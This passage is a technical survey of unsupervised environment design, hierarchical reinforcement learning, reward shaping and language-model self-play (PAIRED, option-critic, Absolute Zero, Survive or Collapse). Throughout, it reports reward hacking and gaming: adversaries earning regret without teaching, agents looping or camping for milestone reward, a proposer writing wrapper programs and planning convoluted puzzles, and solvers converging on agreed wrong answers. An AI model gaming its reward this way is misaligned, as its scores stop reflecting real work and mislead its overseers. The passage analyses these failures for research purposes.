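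Both solvers make several attempts at each maze. The adversary's actual reward is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average, which Dennis and colleagues found less noisy than a comparison of single attempts. But this reward can reflect luck. Suppose the goal is behind one of four identical doors, the adversary keeps changing which one, and a solver has time to open only one door per attempt. Each solver then succeeds in a quarter of its attempts on average. With eight attempts each, the antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 0.90, while the protagonist averages 0.25. The expected regret is 0.65, even though the two are equally good. For any two equally good solvers, the expected regret follows the same formula as the compromise reward based on the solve rate.

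### How the adversary can profit without teaching

PAIRED assumes that the protagonist will learn from environments that the antagonist can solve. If the protagonist doesn't learn, the adversary can keep earning the same reward. For example, if the antagonist scores 0.9 on a simple racetrack and the protagonist scores 0.3, the regret, which is the adversary's reward, is 0.6. On a harder track where both score 0.2, the regret is zero. The adversary therefore earns more by building simple tracks for as long as the protagonist fails to improve on them.

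Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, found this in a car-racing game where the adversary sets twelve points that define a track. Early in training, the adversary found tracks on which the protagonist did badly, and the protagonist never recovered. After about 2 million steps, the tracks became much simpler, but the antagonist kept its lead. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still could not drive round simple circular tracks that the antagonist handled easily, although both had trained on the same tracks with the same learning algorithm.

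These tracks were solvable and well within the ability of a similar agent, so a validity gate would have let them through. They were degenerate only for this protagonist at this stage of its training. The adversary's reward could not distinguish a performance gap that was about to close from one that would last.

Dennis and colleagues had worried about the opposite problem, an antagonist that stops learning and so limits how complex the mazes can become. They proved that if none of the three agents can gain by changing its policy alone, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. This guarantee is weak when the antagonist is poor, because it also holds when both agents fail everywhere. Under the stronger assumption that the adversary and antagonist have found their best joint strategy, the protagonist's largest regret is as small as any policy could make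 it. Neither assumption came close to holding for the racing protagonist.

Mediratta and colleagues also found that the adversary often settled on a narrow range of designs. In one set of experiments, its mazes became emptier as training went on. The two main remedies they tried were giving all three agents a bonus for keeping their choices varied and having the protagonist imitate the antagonist, much as Bob imitates Alice. In the racing game, the bonus alone got the adversary building harder tracks again. The best results came from combining the bonus with having the protagonist and antagonist imitate each other.

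They also tested the remedies on twelve mazes after training the agents with at most 25 blocks per maze:

| Training method | Average share of attempts solved |
|---|---|
| Original PAIRED | 0.24 |
| Variety bonus | 0.45 |
| Protagonist imitates antagonist | 0.18 |
| Variety bonus, and protagonist imitates antagonist | 0.59 |
| Robust Prioritised Level Replay | 0.64 |

Imitation alone did not help here, probably because the two solvers already performed about equally well in training. The improved PAIRED roughly matched Prioritised Level Replay (PLR), which has no learned adversary. PLR creates environments at random and returns to those where it estimates the most regret. Its robust version trains the agent only on the environments it returns to.

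### Regret that training cannot reduce

Regret can mislead a proposer even when it is measured exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching it scores 1 and choosing the wrong side scores −1. An agent that guesses averages 0, while one that knew the correct side would score 1, so the regret is 1 in both mazes. Always turning left would reduce the regret to 0 in one maze but raise it to 2 in the other. The agent therefore cannot get its worst-case regret below 1.

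Suppose the adversary can also build ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal scores 0.9 and failing scores 0, so regret is at most 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret will keep choosing T-mazes, with the goal on each side half the time, although the agent has nothing left to learn from them. It may never choose the ordinary mazes, which the agent could still learn to solve. The adversary keeps earning reward from T-mazes because practice does not improve the agent's results, as with the rigged test that passes 26% of submissions at random.

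To remedy this, Beukman and colleagues train the agent in stages. Once the agent can no longer reduce its regret in the environments where regret is highest, their algorithm freezes its behaviour in the situations that arise there. The adversary must then choose among the remaining environments, and the process repeats. In their experiments, the agent kept learning after ordinary regret-based training had stalled. The full procedure would have to work through every possible environment, which they acknowledge is impractical, so they present it as a proof of concept.

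### Estimates that favour tasks already mastered

In most settings, nobody can calculate the exact regret. PLR and ACCEL, a similar method that also makes random changes to promising environments, estimate it using the agent's own predictions of its score. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two such estimates. One is the agent's best score so far in an environment minus the score it predicts. If the agent always succeeds and scores 1 but predicts only 0.6, the estimate is 0.4, even though the true regret is zero. If it has never succeeded, its best score is 0 and the estimate cannot be positive. The other estimate averages how far results exceed predictions, ignoring any shortfalls.

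Rutherford and colleagues compared these estimates with the agent's success rates in 2,500 simulated robot-navigation environments, which ranged from never solved to always solved. They defined learnability as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, so it is highest for environments that the agent solves half the time. The best-score estimate did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success. The other estimate correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that it also gave high priority to environments the agent had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the agent's predictions were poor because it could see only a small part of its surroundings.

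This amounts to choosing trivial tasks by mistake. Neither PLR nor ACCEL trains a proposer to seek out such tasks, but using a faulty score to select what the agent practises has a similar effect.

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling for Learnability, measures the agent's success rate, *p*, directly. In its standard form, it tries the agent on 5,000 random environments and keeps the 1,000 with the highest *p*(1 − *p*). Half of the training then uses these environments and half uses new random ones. They compared methods by testing each trained agent on 10,000 random solvable environments and looking at those where it did worst. Their method beat PLR in all four sets of experiments, and ACCEL wherever they compared the two.

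In a simple setting, they also tried selecting environments by true regret, which they did by using only solvable environments and ranking them by 1 − *p*. This worked about as well as selecting by learnability, so the problem in that setting was the regret estimates, not regret itself. When they allowed unsolvable environments, the same ranking performed poorly because it favoured impossible tasks. They did not test PAIRED's estimate, which compares two solvers.

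Selecting by learnability would not solve the T-maze problem either. An agent that guesses succeeds half of the time in each T-maze, so *p*(1 − *p*) is at its maximum of 0.25. The two mazes would drop out of the selection only if the agent always turned the same way, since it would then always succeed in one and always fail in the other.

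## One agent splits a goal into subgoals: hierarchical reinforcement learning

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent receives a goal from outside and chooses only the subgoals that lead to it, whereas Alice and PAIRED's adversary set whole tasks. One part of the agent, the manager, proposes the subgoals, and another part, the worker, tries to reach them.

### Paying the worker to obey

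In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1992) modelled their system on a feudal estate, with several levels of managers. Each manager sets tasks for the level below, and only the lowest level acts in the world. Under what they call reward hiding, a manager rewards its worker for carrying out an order, even if the order was a mistake and the manager's own task fails. A worker that disobeys gets no reward, even if it happens to complete the manager's task. Low-level workers can therefore learn to carry out their tasks before the system has ever reached the main goal.

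Dayan and Hinton tested this in a maze of 32 by 32 squares. The top manager was responsible for the whole maze, and each lower level divided its regions into quarters. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring region or a search of the current one. It learned from the result only if every level below had obeyed, so that it judged its orders by what the paper calls "honest labour".

The feudal system started more slowly than an ordinary learner because many of its early movements did not carry out any order. Later it learned the way to the goal much faster, and it did so again after the researchers moved the goal, because the workers already knew how to get from one region to another. Dayan and Hinton advise caution about the comparison, since they had hardly tuned either system. They also point out that each worker has to learn every task its manager sets, including the useless ones.

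This arrangement gives no part of the system a reason to choose easy subgoals. The worker earns reward for completing its subgoal but cannot choose it. The manager chooses the worker's subgoal, but its own reward depends on how well it does its own task, and the top manager's task is the external goal. An agent can gain reward by setting itself easy problems like 2 + 2 only if the same part of it chooses the problem and receives the reward for solving it.

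### Options that shrink or take over

Other designers dropped subgoal rewards altogether. An option is a course of action that can last many steps, such as walking to a door. It has a rule for where it can start, its own policy, and a probability of stopping in each state. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) trained all the options, and the choice between them, on reward from the main task. In a grid of four connected rooms, they moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, and the agent found the new goal faster than two learners without options. Its options also tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had marked doorways as useful.

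Without a subgoal reward there is nothing for the agent to collect by choosing badly. But the options tended to shrink. After each step, the training algorithm compares *Q*, the reward the agent can expect if it continues with the current option, with *V*, the reward it can expect if it chooses again:

advantage of continuing = *Q* − *V*.

A positive advantage makes the option less likely to stop in that state, and a negative one makes it more likely to. If the agent always chooses the best option, *V* equals the highest *Q* available, so the advantage is never above zero and training can only make options more likely to stop. Bacon and colleagues expected something like this, because an agent can in theory solve any such task one step at a time. They added 0.01 to the advantage so that an option close to the best would count as worth continuing.

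Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, treated this margin as the cost of making a decision and called it the deliberation cost. They tested it on four Atari video games. Without it, the agent soon learned to end every option after a single step. In Amidar, where the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, an agent trained with the cost kept to one option along a path and switched at intersections. In one version of the method, a cost of 0.02 raised the score in Amidar from 512 to 880 and the score in Hero from 2,625 to 20,100. With a cost of 0.03, the Hero score was 13,490. The best cost also varies from game to game, because a cost that matters where rewards are small has little effect where they are large.

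A cost for stopping can cause the opposite problem. An option that lasts ten steps spreads a cost of 0.02 over all ten, at 0.002 per step, and an option that never stops pays nothing. If the cost is too high, one option may take over the whole task. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, compared several costs in the four-room grid. Every method reached the goal in every test, but the routes differed:

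| Cost of stopping | Average steps to the goal | Average steps per option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 1.5 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| Falls the longer an option has lasted | 68.7 | 27.3 |
| Based on the value of the alternatives | 19.1 | 3.0 |

When the penalty fell over time, a typical journey used two or three options and was more than twice as long as it was with no penalty.

The last row is Ammoura and colleagues' own method. The cost of stopping is the gap between the current option's value and the best alternative's, or zero if an alternative is at least as good. If continuing is worth 0.8 and the best alternative 0.6, the cost is 0.2. They show that the agent can't learn the cost by maximising its total reward, because the cost is only ever subtracted from that total and the agent would learn to set it to zero. They therefore train the cost separately to match the gap.

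In Pinball, a game of steering a ball around obstacles, the researchers moved the goal halfway through training. Their agent reached the new position in 52% of the next ten episodes, compared with 18% with a fixed penalty and 15% with the penalty that fell over time. Results varied widely between the ten runs of each method, and all of them recovered eventually.

Shrinking and takeover are hardly reward hacking, because the agent still earns its reward by doing the main task, but it loses the benefit of having a hierarchy. This loss may not show in the main-task score, since an agent whose options last one step can still play well.

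### Subgoals that are out of reach

Levy and colleagues' Hierarchical Actor-Critic, presented in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017), again uses explicit subgoals. The manager chooses a state as the subgoal, and the worker has *H* actions to reach it. Early in training the worker misses most subgoals, so even sensible ones look bad in the manager's training data. The algorithm corrects for this in hindsight by replacing the chosen subgoal in that data with the state the worker reached. If the manager chose the door and the worker got as far as the table, the data records the table as the manager's choice.

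The drawback is that every such record contains a subgoal the worker reached. A subgoal on the far side of the building never appears in the records, so the manager never learns that it is a poor choice. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018), which describes the same algorithm, explains that the manager can then keep producing the same unrealistic subgoal.

The remedy is subgoal testing. On some turns, the algorithm checks whether the worker can reach the subgoal that the manager really proposed. If the worker misses it, the manager receives a penalty of −*H*. The effect depends on the subgoal:

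- If even a perfect worker could not reach it in *H* actions, the manager's only records of it are penalties, so it learns a value of −*H*.
- If the current worker can reach it, its value stays close to the one learned in hindsight.
- If it is within *H* actions but the current worker still misses it, its value is a weighted average of the other two.

If *H* is 10, the hindsight value is −3 and one record in five is a penalty, the manager learns a value of 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × (−10) = −4.4. The hindsight value usually has more weight because the algorithm adds a hindsight record after every subgoal but tests only some subgoals. The manager can therefore still propose subgoals that the worker has not yet mastered.

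Because of testing, the manager may get credit for a subgoal in one episode and a penalty for it in another. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* suggests that these differences average out and fade as the worker's policy stabilizes. A later paper on robot control, *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020), found subgoal testing and both of Levy and colleagues' hindsight techniques effective and adopted all three.

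The test does not penalize the manager for setting subgoals that the worker has already reached. If the manager asks for the worker's current state, the worker succeeds at once and the only loss is a turn. That loss is enough to discourage such subgoals when the manager's reward depends on reaching the main goal quickly, as in the feudal maze. If the manager were instead rewarded whenever its worker succeeded, asking for the current state would be its best choice.

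### Collecting the same reward repeatedly

A simpler design uses a single agent instead of a separate manager and worker. The agent gets a reward for each step towards the goal as well as for the goal itself, and tries to maximise the sum. Randløv and Alstrøm did this in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), where a simulated bicycle had to stay upright and travel to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal. The circles were around the starting point, although the bicycle is often described as circling its goal.

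*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) recounts a similar case that Ibarz and colleagues reported in 2018. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward function learned from human feedback, which gave high scores to promising positions. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because it could collect reward on the ladder indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game and the reward.

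In both cases, people set the milestones, directly or through their feedback. An agent that sets its own milestones, as in the later system Explorer-Zero, could also choose them because their rewards are easy to collect again.

### Means and ends

Marklund and colleagues ask how much reward for a milestone it takes to cause this behaviour. They call goals wanted for their own sake terminal and goals wanted as a means to something else instrumental. The true reward, *r*, measures only how good a state is in itself. The value, *V*\*, measures how much reward an agent can expect from that state onwards if it acts as well as possible, compared with its long-run average. The top of the ladder has a high value because it leads to the key, but it has no reward of its own.

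Suppose training uses a proxy reward, *r̂*. It conflates reward and value if, for some positive number *c* and some constant *k*,

*c* *r̂* + *k* = (1 − β)*r* + β*V*\*,

where β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. The numbers *c* and *k* are there because rescaling all rewards, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy is best. With a β of 0.05, the proxy is 95% reward and 5% value.

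The example has three states. An agent in the common state earns 0 per step. If it tries to move on, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal, where it earns −1. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, where it earns a large reward, *M*. After one step at the terminal goal, it returns to the common state.

With *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01, and with value measured relative to the common state, the figures are:

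| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

An agent that always moves on spends most of its time waiting in the common state. On average, it earns a true reward of about 0.97 per step and a proxy reward of about 1.02. If it stays at the instrumental goal instead, its proxy reward is 3.9 per step, so training on the proxy teaches it to stay. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, a β of just over 0.02 is enough for staying to earn more proxy reward than moving on.

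Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens in their example however small the degree of conflation, as long as *M* is large enough and ε is small enough. It happens because the agent cannot return often to the high-reward state and can remain in a state with high value but low reward. If ε were 0.5, a β of 0.05 would do no harm, because moving on would earn a proxy reward of about 25 per step and staying would earn only about 1.5.

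The result suggests that rewarding instrumental goals can do more than nudge an agent along the route a person would take. However, the paper proves this only for one small example and leaves a more general theorem to future work. Marklund and colleagues also expect their formula to be too strict for real reward functions, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

They do show how conflation can arise from ordinary training methods. People often prefer an action for what it will lead to, but a common method of learning rewards from their choices assumes they judge only what has already happened. If people compare single steps by reward plus future value, and there are enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, which corresponds to β = 1.

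They describe a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A system that learned from transcripts might earn reward for each short success and lose its source of reward once the patient was cured. It could therefore earn the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

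### A bonus that cancels round a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that cannot cause this. The designer gives each state *s* a number, its potential Φ(*s*), which might estimate how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

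The discount factor, γ, is how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now. When γ is 1, the agent gains reward equal to the rise in potential when it moves closer to the goal, and loses the same amount if it goes back to where it was.

Suppose the bicycle can ride in a loop through states A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 3 and 6:

| Move | Bonus for progress only | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.9 |
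|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| B to C | 3 | 3 | 2.4 |
| C to A | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Total for one loop, discounted | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the second reward arrives one step after the first and the third arrives two steps after it, so with discounting the total is 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.81 × 6 = 0. The agent earns 6 from the progress bonus each time it rides the loop, but gains nothing overall from the potential-based bonus.

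The same cancellation happens on any route. Each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only the first and last potentials affect the total bonus. If the potential is zero once the task is over, the total is −Φ(start) whatever the agent did in between. Ng and colleagues proved that the bonus leaves the set of best policies unchanged. They also proved a partial converse, that any other form of bonus changes the best policy in some environment.

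The method works for subgoals too. Klassen describes one of their experiments, in which an agent had to collect four flags in order and then go to a final square. The potential was −*t*(4.5 − *n*)/5, where *n* is the number of flags collected and *t* is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the final square directly. If *t* is 40, each flag raises the potential by 8. The agent cannot earn those 8 points again from the same flag, because each flag raises *n* only once.

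Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be *V*\*, which would make learning easy. The same quantity causes the problem in Marklund and colleagues' example, where the agent receives part of this value on every step that it stays at the instrumental goal. When *V*\* is used as a potential instead, the agent gets a bonus for arriving at the instrumental goal, but if γ is 1, staying there adds nothing to the true reward of −1 per step.

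Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner with this bonus makes the same updates as one without it that starts with the potentials added to its initial estimates of future reward. The potential therefore works like a first guess, which experience can correct. A bad guess may still slow learning, and the guarantee about the best policy does not limit how long an agent will take to find it.

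### If the agent chooses the potential

The original theorem assumes that the potential stays fixed. An agent that chooses its own subgoals would probably change the potential, and could time the changes to gain extra reward. In the loop above, it could arrive at C, collect the bonus for a potential of 6, lower C's potential to 0 and leave without losing any points. The loop would again earn 6 points. The chapter *Reward Shaping* notes that Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change over time. Their version prevents this exploit by subtracting, when the agent leaves a state, the potential that the state had when the agent arrived.

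The starting potential is also a problem if the agent sets it. When somebody else sets the potential, −Φ(start) is a constant that the agent cannot affect. An agent that sets its own could declare its starting point to be worth −1,000 and earn 1,000 extra points by the end of the task without performing any better. Fixing the potential at zero at both the start and the end would prevent this. The agent's subgoals could then affect the timing of its rewards within an episode, but not their discounted total.

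That would also remove any direct reward for choosing good subgoals, so the agent would benefit from them only by learning the main task sooner. And the theorem guarantees only that the best policies for an existing main reward remain the best. It doesn't apply to an agent that invents all its goals and has no external target.

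## Programming puzzles checked by running the code: Absolute Zero

In Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues built in 2025, one language model writes short Python programs, turns them into puzzles and tries to solve them. It starts from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and no person supplies problems or answers. Running the programs in Python provides an outside check, because it shows what they do regardless of the model's predictions.

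### Three puzzles from one program

Each puzzle involves a program, an input and the resulting output. For example:

```python
def f(xs):
    return sum(xs) * len(xs)
```

Given the input [1, 2, 3], this program multiplies the sum, 6, by the length, 3, and returns 18. The system can make three kinds of task from it:

- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
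- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output, 18, and looks for an input that produces it. The verifier runs the program on the solver's answer, so [18] is as good as [1, 2, 3].
- **Induction:** the solver sees five inputs with their outputs, such as [4] with 4 and [2, 5] with 14, plus a short description, and writes the program. The verifier also tries five hidden inputs, so a program that only lists the known answers fails.

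For deduction and abduction, the proposer sees six earlier examples and is told to write a program and an input that differ from them. For induction, it takes an earlier program and writes ten inputs and the description.

Python then checks that each proposed program runs, returns something, and doesn't use certain modules, such as those for random numbers and dates. The program must also return the same output when called twice. This test takes little compute, but a program with two equally likely outputs passes it half the time.

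A proposal that fails these checks earns −1. A valid one earns the compromise reward described earlier, which is 1 − *s* if the solver succeeds in some but not all of its eight attempts, and zero otherwise. Every valid puzzle, even one that earns zero, joins the collection from which the system draws examples and practice tasks. The solver may therefore still practise on trivial programs, although the proposer has no incentive to write them.

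### Gains on problems written by people

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. These were external targets, since neither role earned reward for them. The scores are average percentages before and after training:

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
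| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

Larger Qwen models gained more, and most of the improvement was in mathematics, although the system practised only on code. This is good evidence that many of the puzzles were not degenerate.

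The 7-billion-parameter coding model also scored higher than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems, 50.4 to 48.6. This comparison slightly favors Absolute Zero, because the two models started from different versions of Qwen. When Absolute Zero started from the same general-purpose version as the other model, it scored 46.8. That is still impressive for a system trained without human-written problems, since the other model was trained on 57,000 of them.

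### How much the proposer's reward adds

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver. The same model still wrote the puzzles, but it earned no reward for them. The overall score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Since the untrained model scored 39.8, about 80% of the gain remained without a reward for writing puzzles.

Other changes lowered the score more. Hiding earlier puzzles from the proposer reduced it to 43.8, as did removing induction tasks. Training on deduction alone reduced it to 43.3.

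A proposer that receives no reward cannot hack one, so a designer might reasonably give up 1.4 points to avoid the risk. But the loss seems to vary between systems. In *ANCORA* (2026), which applies self-play to verified code, a version that did not train the proposer finished 14.4 points behind the full system. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) also found consistently lower scores with a frozen proposer, and attributes them to questions that stopped becoming harder or more varied. In Absolute Zero, the proposer shared a model with the solver, so it changed whenever the solver learned, even without a reward of its own. This may partly explain why rewarding it added so little.

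### Wrappers, leaked answers and convoluted code

An appendix to the Absolute Zero paper describes ideas that did not help, including making puzzles harder by building new programs out of old ones. About half the time, the proposer had to use one to three earlier programs in its new one, and a filter removed new programs that left any of them out.

The model often wrote a program *f* that called an earlier program *g* and returned its result unchanged, so *f*(*x*) was just *g*(*x*). The new program was valid and used the earlier one as required, but it was equally hard to solve. If the solver had solved the original in two of eight attempts, the copy could earn the same 0.75. Zhao and colleagues do not establish that the reward caused this, and returning *g*(*x*) is also the easiest way to follow the instruction. They suggest running both programs and penalising identical results, but did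 not try it. A program that added 1 to the result would avoid the penalty.

Some puzzles also leaked their answers through variables defined outside the main function. Zhao and colleagues wrote a procedure to remove these variables, but performance dropped, so they put them back. They suggest that the solver still does some useful reasoning when it can see the answer. However, they report the drop on the self-play puzzles, where hiding the answers would lower scores anyway. Removing comments from the code also hurt performance, perhaps because some puzzles were impossible to solve without the hints in the comments.

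The proposer also showed milder signs of needless complexity. Its programs were on average slightly more complex than the solver's programs for the same job, by 0.27 on a standard measure of code complexity. In one case, the Llama model's written reasoning included a plan to "Design an absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" that would outsmart both machines and people. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a safety warning. The plan is also in line with the proposer's instructions and reward, since both favour hard puzzles.

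### Harder puzzles over time

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) measured whether the puzzles got harder during training. It gave 800 deduction puzzles from different stages of training to the same two models, the finished Absolute Zero model and the one it started from. Later puzzles had lower solve rates. Because the solvers stayed the same, the drop must have come from the puzzles.

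They then tried paying the proposer most for puzzles that the solver gets right half the time. The reward was

1 − 2|*s* − 0.5|,

with zero again for puzzles that all or none of the attempts solved. One success in eight now earned 0.25 instead of 0.875, and four in eight earned 1 instead of 0.5. This lower target difficulty reduced final validation accuracy by 2%. The mathematics system R-Zero uses a similar reward successfully, so Chae and colleagues suspect that its gains come from elsewhere in its design. A difference of 2% in one system is thin evidence for either target.

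They also found that the trained models did better than the original ones when each had only a few attempts at a problem. With many attempts, the original models did at least as well, though their small lead was not statistically significant. This suggests that self-play mainly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. Chae and colleagues conclude that the proposer drives the improvement by supplying ever harder puzzles. Their experiments show that the puzzles got harder, but not that this caused the gains. Performance also fell only slightly when the proposer went unrewarded, which counts against their conclusion.

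In *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, a Stanford course report, Allen and Stäblein trained a much smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to make and solve arithmetic puzzles. When they updated the proposer aggressively, its puzzles became so easy that the solver got nearly all of them right. The proposer's reward then fell to zero, so this was a training failure rather than reward hacking.

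### Seven runs, with and without a gate

Absolute Zero always had both a validity gate and a verifier with access to the true output. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu and colleagues varied the two separately, using the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base and only the deduction task.

The solver was rewarded in one of two ways. Each answer earned either 1 for matching the program's true output, or the share of the solver's 16 attempts that gave the same answer. Under the second method, if 12 of the 16 attempts gave 7, each of those 12 earned 0.75, whether or not 7 was right.

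The proposer always earned 1 − *s*, where *s* was either the share of attempts that matched the true output or the share that matched the output the proposer had predicted. As the paper defines it, this reward has no exception for puzzles that no attempt solves.

The gate was the repeat-run check described earlier. With it off, any proposal in a readable format entered training. Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations, each in Python and in a simpler twin language:

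| Proposer's answers compared with | Solver rewarded for | Gate | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in twin language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own prediction | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own prediction | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
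| Its own prediction | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| *Untrained model* | | | *0.14* | *0.53* |

In Python, every run with the gate did far better than the untrained model, while all the runs without it ended with almost no correct answers. The pattern was the same on tests of predicting inputs and writing code, which the models had not practised.

### Programs with no single right answer

When the solver earned reward for giving a program's true output, ambiguous programs caused trouble. For example, a program might put some words into a set, which has no fixed order, and join them into one string. Python may print "red blue" on one run and "blue red" on the next. The outputs of other programs depended on how Python displays decimals or on changes the program made to its environment.

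Without the gate, the training pool filled with such programs. The verifier still compared each answer with a recorded output, but a solver could match it only by luck. This benefited the proposer, which receives the full reward of 1 for a puzzle that nobody solves. These tasks are unanswerable, and the verifier's access to the true output doesn't help because they have no single true output.

Unpredictable marking explains why the solver stopped learning, but it does not explain as well why accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost zero, since random rewards should roughly cancel out over many puzzles. Pu and colleagues do not separate the effects of ambiguous programs from those of programs that crash, which the open gate also let in.

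The check in Absolute Zero might miss some of these programs too. It calls the function twice within one run of Python, where the order of a set of words usually stays the same. The order can change when Python restarts, so the check would need two separate runs to catch the change.

### Agreement on wrong answers

A solver rewarded for agreement among its attempts can score well more easily, by giving the same answer every time. If all 16 attempts answer 0, each earns the maximum reward of 1, even if 0 is wrong. Because the scores are all equal, GRPO then doesn't change the solver.

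Pu and colleagues tracked this by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its agreement reward. Without the gate, the gap reached about 1.0, the largest possible, within roughly 200 training steps, which means the solver was agreeing almost perfectly on answers that were almost all wrong. With the gate and the same reward, the gap stayed near zero.

Once the false consensus had formed, bad puzzles earned more reward than good ones, so their influence on training was not small. They earned more because the solver's answers agreed most easily on ambiguous puzzles.

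The collapse came sooner when the proposer's reward used true outputs than when it used the proposer's own predictions. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that using true outputs leads the proposer to write clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts quickly converge. The solver therefore reaches complete agreement faster, and its reward does not depend on whether the agreed answer is right.

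The proposer's reward cannot correct this either. Under the paper's formulas, when every answer is the same and wrong, the solver earns the maximum reward of 1 for agreement and the proposer earns the maximum of 1 for difficulty.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. With the gate on, all the puzzles were clean and the agreement reward worked well, so clean puzzles cannot cause a collapse by themselves. The paradox also depends on how fast the runs collapsed in Python, where both ended near zero. In the twin language, the run whose proposer used true outputs finished higher, at 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the other run.

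### Letting some invalid tasks in

A gate in real use will make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues tested gates that admitted every valid puzzle and a fixed percentage of the invalid ones. They rewarded the solver for agreeing with the proposer's own predictions, which served as the reference answers.

| Invalid puzzles admitted | Accuracy at predicting outputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
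| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

These percentages are the share of invalid proposals that pass the check, not the share of admitted puzzles that are invalid. If four in five proposals were invalid, letting 5% of those through would make about one in six admitted puzzles invalid, and letting 40% through would make more than 60% invalid.

The gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on training puzzles widened long before test accuracy fell. With a 5% leak, the gap rose from 0.16 to 0.44, although test accuracy hardly changed. A broader average over several tests was even slower to show the problem. With a 40% leak, that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, although accuracy at predicting outputs had already collapsed.

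Pu and colleagues also kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then opened it by 5%. The model scored about as well as the strict version until step 400, but by step 500 it scored 0.481 and the strict version scored 0.686. They conclude that relaxing the gate does not help even after training has stabilized. Oddly, a 5% leak did more damage when it started later, though differences between individual runs may account for some of this.

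### A language without ambiguous programs

The twin language tested how much of this depended on Python. It has 15 operators and two whole-number variables, and every valid expression gives exactly one whole number. For example, ADD(x, MUL(y, 2)) is 11 when x is 3 and y is 4. The interpreter rejects expressions that divide by zero, and nothing in the language depends on display formats, set order or chance.

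Without the gate, solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse, so false consensus does not require ambiguous programs. Solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed close to the untrained model's 0.53. Pu and colleagues argue that the language serves the same function as the gate here, because it ensures that each answer is either right or wrong.

This limits their claim that no reward is enough without a gate. Without one, none of the rewards they tried prevented a collapse in Python. In the twin language, the outcome depended on the reward, and rewarding true outputs did prevent a collapse.

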